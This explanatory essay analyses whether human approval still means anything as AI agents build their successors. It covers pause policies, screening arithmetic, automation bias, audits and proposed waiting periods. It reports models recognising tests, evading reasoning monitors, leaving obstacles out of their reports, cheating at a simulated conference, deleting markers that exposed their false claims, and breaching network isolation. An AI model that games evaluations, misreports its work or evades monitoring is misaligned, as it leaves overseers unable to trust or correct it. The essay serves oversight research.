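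A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and less careful ones continue, the most capable models will soon come from companies with worse safeguards, and the pause may have made nobody safer. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure is also worth little, and it's better to admit this early. But the condition about a lead makes a pause least likely when companies are level, which is when each has the strongest motive to cut corners. It also requires Anthropic to estimate its rivals' progress using information that they keep secret.

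OpenAI's framework contains a milder exception. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, on conditions that include saying so publicly. In practice, OpenAI paused in September without any assurance that others would. It has since complained of "a real competitive cost" and said that it makes such decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow. OpenAI now proposes requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Both companies have concluded that acting alone puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's policy makes this a reason not to pause, while OpenAI uses it to argue for shared rules, which someone would still have to enforce.

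### What would make human approval meaningful?

In 2024, a group of international scientists called for a red line against AI systems improving themselves or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking, doesn't define them either, but its recommendations describe some of what an approver would need.

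Two of the recommendations should be in place by the time AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". By Clymer and colleagues' definition, a company has reached this point when losing its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than losing half of its software engineers and researchers.

We can roughly apply this to METR's figures for Anthropic. On the central estimate, progress has gone from 1 to 2 and would be about 1.2 without the AI contribution, so removing the agents would reduce it by 40%. If research output grows with the square root of the number of staff, which is only an assumption, losing half the staff would reduce output by 29%, and Anthropic would be past the threshold. At the low end of METR's range, removing the agents would reduce progress by only about 18%, and Anthropic would be short of the threshold. Progress on benchmarks isn't the same as productivity,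 so this doesn't settle the matter, but the threshold no longer looks far off.

At that point, Clymer and colleagues say, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This is the closest the paper comes to explaining what makes approval meaningful, since a signature means little if the person signing doesn't understand what was done. Current practice probably falls short. OpenAI's monitoring passes concerns to automated investigators, which examine the actions and reasoning of other models before people do, and the company expects models to perform most of its security work soon. OpenAI may have good evidence that those investigators are trustworthy, but under the recommendation it has to show that they are.

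Developers should also be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. OpenAI didn't meet this standard in July. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but by its own later account, the company established their likely involvement only on 20 July. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring, which now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

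The other two recommendations apply by the time AI agents can quickly bring about catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. Developers should then quickly tell their home governments about serious risks that emerge, including in models they use only internally. OpenAI published its August suspicion about Astra before release, which is encouraging. But public posts made at the company's discretion aren't a reporting channel, and a government may need details that a company can't safely publish.

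Finally, developers should have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking the critical software. In the September incident, a model got past its company's network isolation weeks after a major tightening. The incident involved limited internet access and no reported theft of weights, but the company can't yet claim to meet that standard. Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most of these practices need over two years of preparation, so a developer who started then would not finish before the spring of 2027.

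The four recommendations don't give anyone the authority to refuse a model. A developer could understand a model perfectly, monitor it, report it and guard it, and still promote it against the advice of everyone who had examined it. For approval to mean anything, somebody has to be able to refuse, and the company has to accept the delay. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds communication tools and not triggers for action, so they don't say who should have this authority.

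### Why a model can pass and still be unsafe

The people who decide whether a model goes forward depend on the evidence they receive. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better in tests than in normal use. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also found that the newer model was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

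Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a candidate model has a dangerous tendency. Safe models always pass its test, and dangerous ones pass 30% of the time when they don't recognise that they are being tested. If dangerous models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 3%. If they recognise it 90% of the time and behave well whenever they do, they pass 93% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 9.4%. The candidate's result looks the same in both cases, so an executive reading the scores can't tell whether the company has learned a lot or almost nothing.

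A model may cause this problem without a hidden plan, because it has learned from training that a certain style of task calls for careful behaviour. OpenAI came close to making this point in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release. It added that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

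AI systems may also have helped to produce the evidence. OpenAI considered the danger that GPT-6.2 Astra might alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments, and noted that such contributions could look like ordinary work. Unintended errors can do the same damage. If model A writes the test for its successor B, the test may lack questions about anything that A is bad at noticing. If A also grades the answers, its bias towards related models may raise B's score. The people deciding whether B goes forward would then see a score that looks clean, even though A helped to build B, wrote its test and graded its answers.

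A common reply is that companies rely on more than one test. Outside groups test the models too, and both the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment. OpenAI's guidelines propose tracking how often models recognise tests and setting levels at which a run would be blocked. Engineers can inspect a model's internal activity, and monitors can track what it does during real work.

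In the example, suppose the company gives five tests of the same kind. If a dangerous model has a 90% chance of recognising each one independently, five passes lower the chance of danger to about 7%. If a model that recognises one test recognises them all, five passes lower it only to 9%. Suppose instead that the company gives one test and also watches several weeks of real work, during which a dangerous model would reveal itself half the time. Passing both lowers the chance to about 5%. Evidence of a different kind is therefore more useful than many more tests of the same kind, provided it doesn't fail for the same reason.

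Outside testers don't share the company's interest in a launch, but a model may recognise their tests too, and their results can conflict. OpenAI's own biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. This is a guess, and differences between the tests could also explain the results. The outside results were still useful, because someone who saw only OpenAI's would have concluded that the model had barely changed.

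Some of the best evidence about a model comes from real work, and a company mostly gets it after approving the model for internal use. OpenAI discovered some of the faults in the model it pulled back in July while using it. A company could sensibly widen a model's use in steps, starting with low-stakes tasks and ending with work on its successors. It would then have weeks of evidence when deciding whether the model should help build later models, the decision that matters most to the lineage, but only if it treats that work as a separate use that needs its own approval.

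## Does human approval still decide anything when machines produce and screen most candidates?

Human approval can still decide a great deal if people set the criteria or see candidates that the software would have dropped, but it decides much less if they see only the candidates the software kept. The calculations below use invented figures to show how this changes as the number of candidates grows.

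### How much of the choice is left to a person?

Suppose a search produces 1,024 candidates, software cuts them to four, and a person picks one. Getting from 1,024 to one takes ten halvings, or bits of selection, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The software does eight of these and the person does two. In general, cutting $N$ candidates to $n$ takes $\log_2(N/n)$ bits. If the search produces 10,240 candidates and the software still leaves four, the software does 11.3 bits of the selection and the person still does two.

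The person's share fell from 20% to 15% as the number of candidates grew tenfold. That is a small loss, and the person could recover it by looking at six or seven finalists instead of four. The low starting share is more concerning than the decline.

A simple yes or no contributes even less. If an approver sees one finalist at a time and refuses 5% of them, each decision carries on average

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.95\log_2 0.95\approx 0.29\ \text{bits}$$

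An approver who refuses half of the finalists contributes one bit per decision, and one who always says yes contributes nothing.

Bits measure how far a choice narrows the field, but not how much the narrowing matters. The calculation assumes that all the candidates had an equal chance at the start. If 1,020 of them didn't work, the software's eight bits were trivial, and the person's two may be the only ones that concern safety. Even an unused veto can have an effect, because staff stop submitting candidates they expect the approver to reject. So an approval rate of 95% could mean that staff have learned what the approver wants, or that the approver signs everything.

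An approver cannot choose a candidate that the software has already removed. Suppose one candidate in ten is unusually reliable at reporting its own mistakes, and the software selects four finalists without considering this trait. The chance that at least one finalist has it is $1-0.9^4$, or 34%, so about two times in three, an approver who cares about the trait will not find it in any finalist.

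### Waiting for a reviewer

The simplest model of a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, gives a rough idea of the delay. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per week. One team reviews them one at a time and can handle $\mu$ per week on average, though some cases take much longer than others. The average time from arrival to decision is then

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

Suppose the team can handle ten cases a week.

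| Cases arriving per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases | Average time if each review takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 | 0.07 weeks |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 | 0.09 weeks |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 | 0.10 weeks |

Going from 9 to 9.9 cases a week adds 10% to the work but makes the wait ten times as long. At ten or more, the backlog grows without limit. If a company finishes a new model about every six weeks, as Anthropic recently did, it will finish another one before a ten-week wait ends.

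The last column shows why careful review is hard to sustain. At 9.9 cases a week, halving the review time per case cuts the wait from ten weeks to about half a working day. Reviewers can get this benefit by reading less, without anyone abolishing the review.

The model is crude. A real backlog would take many months to reach these averages, and managers would add reviewers or turn cases away before then. But automated searches probably deliver candidates in batches, which makes queues longer than the model predicts.

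### A screen that catches 99% of unsafe candidates

Suppose an automated screen passes 1% of the unsafe candidates it tests. The chance that at least one of $m$ unsafe candidates passes is $1-0.99^m$, which is 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100, and nearly 100% for 1,000. About ten of those 1,000 should pass.

The screen would have to be a hundred times better, passing only one unsafe candidate in 10,000, to bring the chance that at least one of 1,000 unsafe candidates passes back down to 10%. Adding a second screen that also passes 1% would achieve this if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's. But if the second screen missed half of the unsafe candidates that the first one missed, the chance that at least one passed both would still be over 99%.

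The calculation also assumes that each candidate's result is independent of the others. Candidates from one search are often closely related, and if all 1,000 had the same flaw, the screen might catch all of them or none. The chance of any failure could then be as low as 1%, but a failure would let through all 1,000. Passing the screen also doesn't guarantee promotion, since most candidates that pass will lose to a better one. The 63% is the chance that at least one flawed candidate reaches the people at the next stage.

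### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a short review of the research, describes two kinds of error that result. People follow incorrect advice, and they miss problems that the system didn't flag. An approver could make either error by promoting a model that the software wrongly rated as safe.

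Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. These figures don't apply directly to hospitals because the product was simulated and its error rate was high.

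Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of their cases had bad advice, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

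Other studies find much smaller effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to follow incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected *correct* advice in about 45% of trials. If approvers behaved the same way, they would turn down many good candidates, which is safer than approving bad ones but gives the company a reason to remove the approvers.

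Expertise and a realistic task also seem to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the others used paid online workers with little reason to care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors with and without a chatbot's help. That is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show how many of its mistakes they would catch.

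Some of the conditions that make checking easy are missing when people approve AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. An approver who doubts a model's safety score might need a week of new experiments to check it, whereas a cadet can compare an aircraft's tail with a picture.

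A very good screen can also make its reviewers worse. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one in 1,000 cases that reach the team is unsafe, and the team handles ten cases a week, it will see an unsafe one about every two years. People are unlikely to stay alert for that long.

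Even imperfect reviewers are worth having, though. Suppose they look at every candidate that passes the 99% screen and catch three quarters of the unsafe ones. With 100 unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% with the screen alone and 22% with the reviewers added. With 1,000 unsafe candidates, the chance is still 92% even with the reviewers.

Two remedies can improve those odds. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on a machine's answer if they have to commit to their own first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of another remedy with 72 doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three models from different families rated its advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence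 interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be quite small, but both remedies take little effort. An approver could write down a decision from the raw evidence before seeing the software's ranking.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on human approval under a growing load comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.

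The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

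Applied to the growth in volume, these shares imply that people did more careful reviewing in total than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that got a commented review rose from about 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster.

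This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old review had been unnecessary. But he and his colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had chosen to use AI heavily. Software engineers can usually undo a bad change within minutes, whereas a company that finds a fault in a model may already have used that model to build the next one.

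### Half an hour at a simulated conference

People can respond too late even when an automated check works. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an analyst's blog post, reports that Google DeepMind researchers placed a hundred AI agents in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing. Some agents copied it, and others reported the cheating, including one that sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, before people read the complaints.

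The lightly loaded team in the queue example, which takes one working day (0.2 weeks) per case, would also have been much too late. The conference was a closed experiment with nothing at stake, so the researchers had no urgent reason to watch it. Still, it is a good argument for deciding beforehand that certain complaints stop the process automatically, so that people can take their time deciding whether to restart it. It doesn't show that AI agents will generally report one another.

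### Reviewing only high-stakes promotions

A company could reserve its reviewers for the few decisions that matter most. If it finishes a model every six weeks and requires approval at all four of the gates described earlier, they would make about 35 decisions a year. The team that can handle ten cases a week could then spend about fifteen times as long on each one.

This largely solves the queue problem, and I expect most companies to adopt some version of it, but somebody still has to decide what counts as high-stakes. If software decides case by case, it becomes another screen with its own errors. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and monitoring which code people no longer look at. For AI research, a simple rule might require a person to review every change to graders, safety data, monitors or tests, however minor it seems. The reward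 behind ChatGPT's goblins applied to an optional personality setting, which few people would have called high-stakes.

Reviewers also need to know what would make them refuse. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) propose strict pass-or-fail conditions, so that a high score on one measure can't make up for a breach on another. These conditions would make it harder to persuade an approver to give in just before a launch, but they don't affect the 1,020 candidates that the software rejected before the approver saw any.

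### Random audits

In an audit, reviewers examine a random sample of cases thoroughly and use the results to judge the whole process. The same arithmetic applies to spot checks of a training run. If a fault affects one case in ten, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If it affects one in a hundred, reviewers need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

These numbers barely depend on the total number of cases, so a sample of 300 works almost as well for a million candidates as for ten thousand. That makes auditing one of the few forms of human review that can keep up with an automated search. At ten cases a week, though, the team would need 30 weeks to review 300, or about five generations of models at the pace above. They would probably find the more common fault within three weeks.

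Audits are poor at finding a single dangerous candidate. If one case in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one. Audits measure how well the screen works, so they should support a separate check on each model the company promotes.

Rejected candidates are worth auditing as well as accepted ones, because only the rejects show whether the software has been discarding models that people would have wanted, such as the ones in the earlier example that reported their own mistakes. The auditors should judge each case before they see the software's verdict, for the reasons given above. The company could also add candidates with known faults without telling the reviewers. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, the company has a rough measure of how well human review works, and it can tell an approver who rarely needs to refuse from one who has stopped reading.

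### AI reviewers, with appeal to a person

AI systems can read every candidate, and in some fields they already review about as well as people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. The scientists rated 60.0% of the criticisms from a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

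However, the AI reviewers tended to make the same criticisms. Pairs of different AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people. Kim and colleagues also identified 16 weaknesses that recurred among the AI reviewers but not among the people, such as a poor grasp of a subfield's conventions and losing track of material spread over many files. A panel of five AI reviewers may therefore provide far fewer than five independent opinions. The models tested are now several generations old, so the specific weaknesses may have changed.

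*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar impression among authors and reviewers surveyed at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed, although 53.9% found the AI reviews useful.

Overlap in what reviewers notice doesn't directly measure overlap in what they miss, which matters more here. There are good reasons to expect an AI reviewer to share blind spots with a candidate from the same lineage. They may have learned from the same data, and the earlier research on judges found that models favour related models. In the screening example, a second screen gave a hundredfold improvement if its errors were independent, but only a twofold improvement if it missed half of what the first one missed. A company should therefore choose a reviewer from a different developer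 where secrecy permits, and test it on known faults that the first reviewer missed, because it can't otherwise know which of the two cases applies.

Letting people appeal to a human reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard, because appeals mostly correct wrongful rejections, and the more serious mistake is approving an unsafe candidate. A researcher whose favourite candidate has failed will ask for another look, but nobody appeals when an unsafe candidate passes, since everyone who worked on it is pleased.

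Appeals would help more if employees, outside testers and other AI systems could also object to a *pass*, and if a serious objection paused the promotion. But there could be too many objections for people to review. Frontier reports that, according to Anthropic, some 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, with automated monitors checking their actions before execution. If one agent in a thousand raised an objection each week, a team that could handle ten would receive 30. Software would have to sort them, and it could easily discard an important one. Random audits of the discarded objections would at least show how often this happened.

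### Setting the criteria instead of judging the cases

People could decide only what the software selects for and leave the individual cases to it. In the first calculation, if a person wrote the rule that cut 1,024 candidates to four, the software's eight choices carried out that person's decision. Writing the rule also takes a person about the same amount of work whether it sorts a thousand candidates or a million.

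However, a larger search is more likely to find any loophole in the rule. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a loophole that gives it the highest possible score. The chance that a search includes such a candidate is 1% with 10 candidates, 64% with 1,024, and nearly 100% with 10,240. That candidate would rank first, whereas an unsafe candidate that merely passes a screen might not. This happened on a small scale when the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers that exposed its false claims.

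Human control over the selection criteria has to include revising them once people see which candidates they favor. One way to find flaws in the criteria is to keep some tests out of the search and give them only to the finalists. A candidate that ranks first on the search's score but near the bottom on the hidden tests has probably found a loophole. The company should use the hidden tests sparingly, because repeatedly selecting on their results would make them part of the search.

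People also need to know what they want well enough to write it down. They often recognise a failure of honesty or good judgement only when they see one, so they would still have to read some cases to find out what their criteria missed. I think controlling the criteria is the strongest of these remedies, but it depends on audits to keep the criteria up to date.

### Can supervision become the main human job?

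The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic that people will adapt by spending a growing share of their work controlling AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay on their blog AI Snake Oil, they expect people and organisations to keep control even of AI far more advanced than today's. They also expect adoption to be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences, partly because regulators insist on it.

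The queue calculation supports them up to a point. Suppose a company moves people from building models to reviewing them and raises its capacity from 10 cases a week to 100. With 99 cases arriving each week, the average wait is one week, so the company has absorbed roughly a tenfold increase in candidates without making its reviews less careful. But it can do this only once or twice before everyone is a reviewer, and the next tenfold increase then brings the backlog back.

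More reviewers also add little to the human share of selection. With 10,240 candidates, having people review ten times as many finalists would raise their share from two of the 13.3 binary choices to 5.3. Extra reviewers reduce errors only if they catch faults that the software and existing reviewers miss.

The reply is much stronger if supervision means writing criteria, running audits and designing automatic stops, since none of these requires a person to review each candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the circuit breakers that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. People write these rules in advance, and the rules halt trading faster than a person could. A limit on how many candidates a search may promote before someone examines the results would work similarly.

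Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is less convincing for AI research itself. A company selling a diagnostic tool has to persuade hospitals to buy it and may need a regulator's approval, but an AI company can start using its own new model for research the day training ends. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject scenarios of very rapid AI progress, and their account relies on institutions having time to adjust. It may be right for most of the economy but wrong for a few companies whose own research is speeding up.

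Incentives can discourage careful review, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. The technology allowed its several hundred engineers to devote more of the day to review, but the company's target counted merged pull requests per engineer. An hour of producing another change therefore helped an engineer's figures more directly than an hour of looking for problems in a colleague's change.

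## Would a waiting period before a new model helps build the next keep people in the loop?

A waiting period would give people time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to examine it. A fixed delay does stay the same length if the company obeys it, whereas review gets less thorough as candidate models multiply and staff get busier.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He presents it as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is one of five principles he suggests for US legislation. The others are risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and broader limits on the pace of frontier AI.

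### The proposed law and Anthropic's trial

AI companies have used AI for small parts of AI development for years, such as writing code that filters data, and Amodei considers this unremarkable. He calls the opposite extreme, full recursive self-improvement, dangerous and thinks it may be possible soon.

He proposes the waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the proposal at length in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). It would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

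Anthropic is experimenting with a much shorter waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of capability research, meaning work intended to improve the abilities of later models. Staff may still use it for work on safety, security and alignment, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

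The essay also announced a separate delay, which most headlines led with. This delay happens once, unlike the 14-day wait, which would recur with every model that advances the frontier. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted this, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

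### How a wait slows the loop

Suppose each model helps to build the next, and a generation takes $T$ days from the moment a model starts work on its successor until the successor finishes training. If every new model must first wait $w$ days, the cycle takes at least $T+w$ days, so the number of generations in a year is at most

$$\frac{365}{T+w}$$

If a generation takes 60 days ($T=60$), a 14-day wait makes the cycle 23% longer and a 60-day wait doubles it. If research sped up until a generation took ten days, the same 14-day wait would make the cycle 140% longer.

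| Length of a generation without a wait | Generations a year, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 42 days | 8.7 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

With a 14-day wait, a new model can help build the next at most about 26 times a year, however fast the research gets. A 60-day wait lowers that limit to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor for this reason. The wait slows development fairly little when each generation takes a long time, and most when generations come quickly.

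In the earlier example, the habit of pleasing graders took about twelve generations to spread to half of all candidates, which is four months at ten days per generation. Adding a 14-day wait to each generation would extend that to more than nine months, and a 60-day wait would extend it to over two years, giving people a much better chance of noticing the habit.

In practice, work on successive models overlaps more than the formula assumes. The unreleased Anthropic models in press accounts of METR's study, Models 2 to 4, finished training about six weeks apart. Work on Model 3 had probably begun before Model 2 was ready, so Model 2 could have helped with only part of it. A wait wouldn't necessarily have moved these dates much, but older models would have done the research. With a 14-day wait, Anthropic's capability researchers would have gone without the newest model for about two weeks in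 every six. With a 60-day wait, Model 3 would have finished training before Model 2 could start on capability research, and the researchers would always have worked with a model one or two behind the newest.

So the formula limits how often a loop can pass through the newest model. It doesn't limit how many models a company trains.

### Older models keep working

Capability research goes on during the wait, with the staff and all the models that have already served their time. Suppose the older models make research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. In 60 days, the older models do work that would have taken 50 days with the new one, so the wait costs only ten days of progress. If $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the two research speeds, the delay is

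$$w\left(1-\frac{v_{\mathrm{old}}}{v_{\mathrm{new}}}\right)$$

A 14-day wait would delay research by a little over two days. But a 60-day wait would delay it by 30 days if the new model would raise the speed of research from 2 to 4. The delay is therefore longest when one generation greatly speeds up research on the next, which is also when people most need the wait.

Lifland has estimated the overall effect with a much more detailed forecasting model. He assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. In the median result, AI able to fully automate AI research arrives about two months later than it otherwise would, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work arrives about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These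 estimates are very uncertain, but they are far below the sum of a full wait for every generation.

In this model, the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities even less, by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The delay's benefit therefore has to come mainly from the security and alignment work done in the meantime.

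### Which models have to wait?

Anthropic itself decides which of its models advance the frontier. A law would need some measure of "significantly greater capabilities", and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

Suppose a new version has to wait if it gains at least five points on a benchmark index, and a company's model improves by one point a week. If the company compares each version only with the one before, no version ever has to wait, although the model gains 52 points in a year. If it has to compare each version with the last one that completed a wait, the fifth week's version has to wait. The rule should use the second comparison. The choice of index also matters, because a model could get much better at research without gaining much on a general benchmark.

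A company could also respond by making fewer, larger jumps. The wait is just as long for a big advance as for a small one, so combining several improvements in one model would reduce the total time spent waiting. But a model that differs a lot from its predecessor is harder to assess, because experience with the old model is a weaker guide to the new one. An agency with the power to extend the wait could offset this by requiring longer waits for larger jumps.

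People could also disagree about when the waiting period should start. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run may already be better than every older model. A rule that covered only finished models would let staff use that checkpoint for research before the 14 days began. And if a company keeps training a model during the wait, the resulting model isn't the one people examined. A well-written rule would cover checkpoints and restart the waiting period after any substantial further training.

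### The exemption for safety work

Without an exemption, a company would have only weaker models to protect itself against a new one. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* argues that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI for monitoring other AI systems, security, and research on alignment and the inner workings of models. It also notes that such research can improve capabilities as well as safety. The author, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity before Amodei's essay came out, supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI.

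This makes the exemption hard to police. Suppose that during its wait a new model builds a better detector of cheating in training tasks. That is safety work by any ordinary definition. But the next model, trained with this detector, can't earn rewards for fake solutions, so it will probably become a better programmer as well as a more honest one.

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends and capability work begins, but doesn't say that anyone would check the 14-day wait, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. Logging is the easier part, because a computing cluster that already signs a record of every training run could also record every job that calls a new model, and an evaluator could read a random sample. A stricter rule could keep the results of exempt work out of capability training until the wait is over.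 Under that rule, the company could use the cheating detector immediately to check its existing models, but would have to wait before using it to train the next one.

The exemption also puts a model that people have barely examined straight to work on tests, monitors and security. If the model has a hidden fault, it could do more harm there than by speeding up training code, because its mistakes could make the same fault harder to find in its successors. During the wait, people should probably review its safety work more closely than anything else it does.

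Outsiders can't easily check the pretraining delay either, since only Anthropic knows the original date. Tech Trenches sees a reason to believe it in Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October. Anthropic had already stated there that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. No comparable document supports the 14 days so far.

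### Does anyone use the time?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), the essay that preceded this proposal, Amodei wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". How much people can learn in that time depends on how often a model's faults appear. A fault that appears on average once in 30 days of ordinary use has a 37% chance of appearing within 14 days, 86% within 60 days and 95% within 90 days. People also have to notice the fault and trace its cause. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before anyone had traced the cause of ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, and an odd word is much easier to spot than a flaw in judgement.

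The wait has one advantage over more testing before internal deployment. Because it bars the new model only from capability research, staff can use the model for other work in the meantime and collect the kind of evidence that tests don't provide. The wait makes helping to build later models a separate step from ordinary internal use, a distinction the companies' frameworks mostly don't make.

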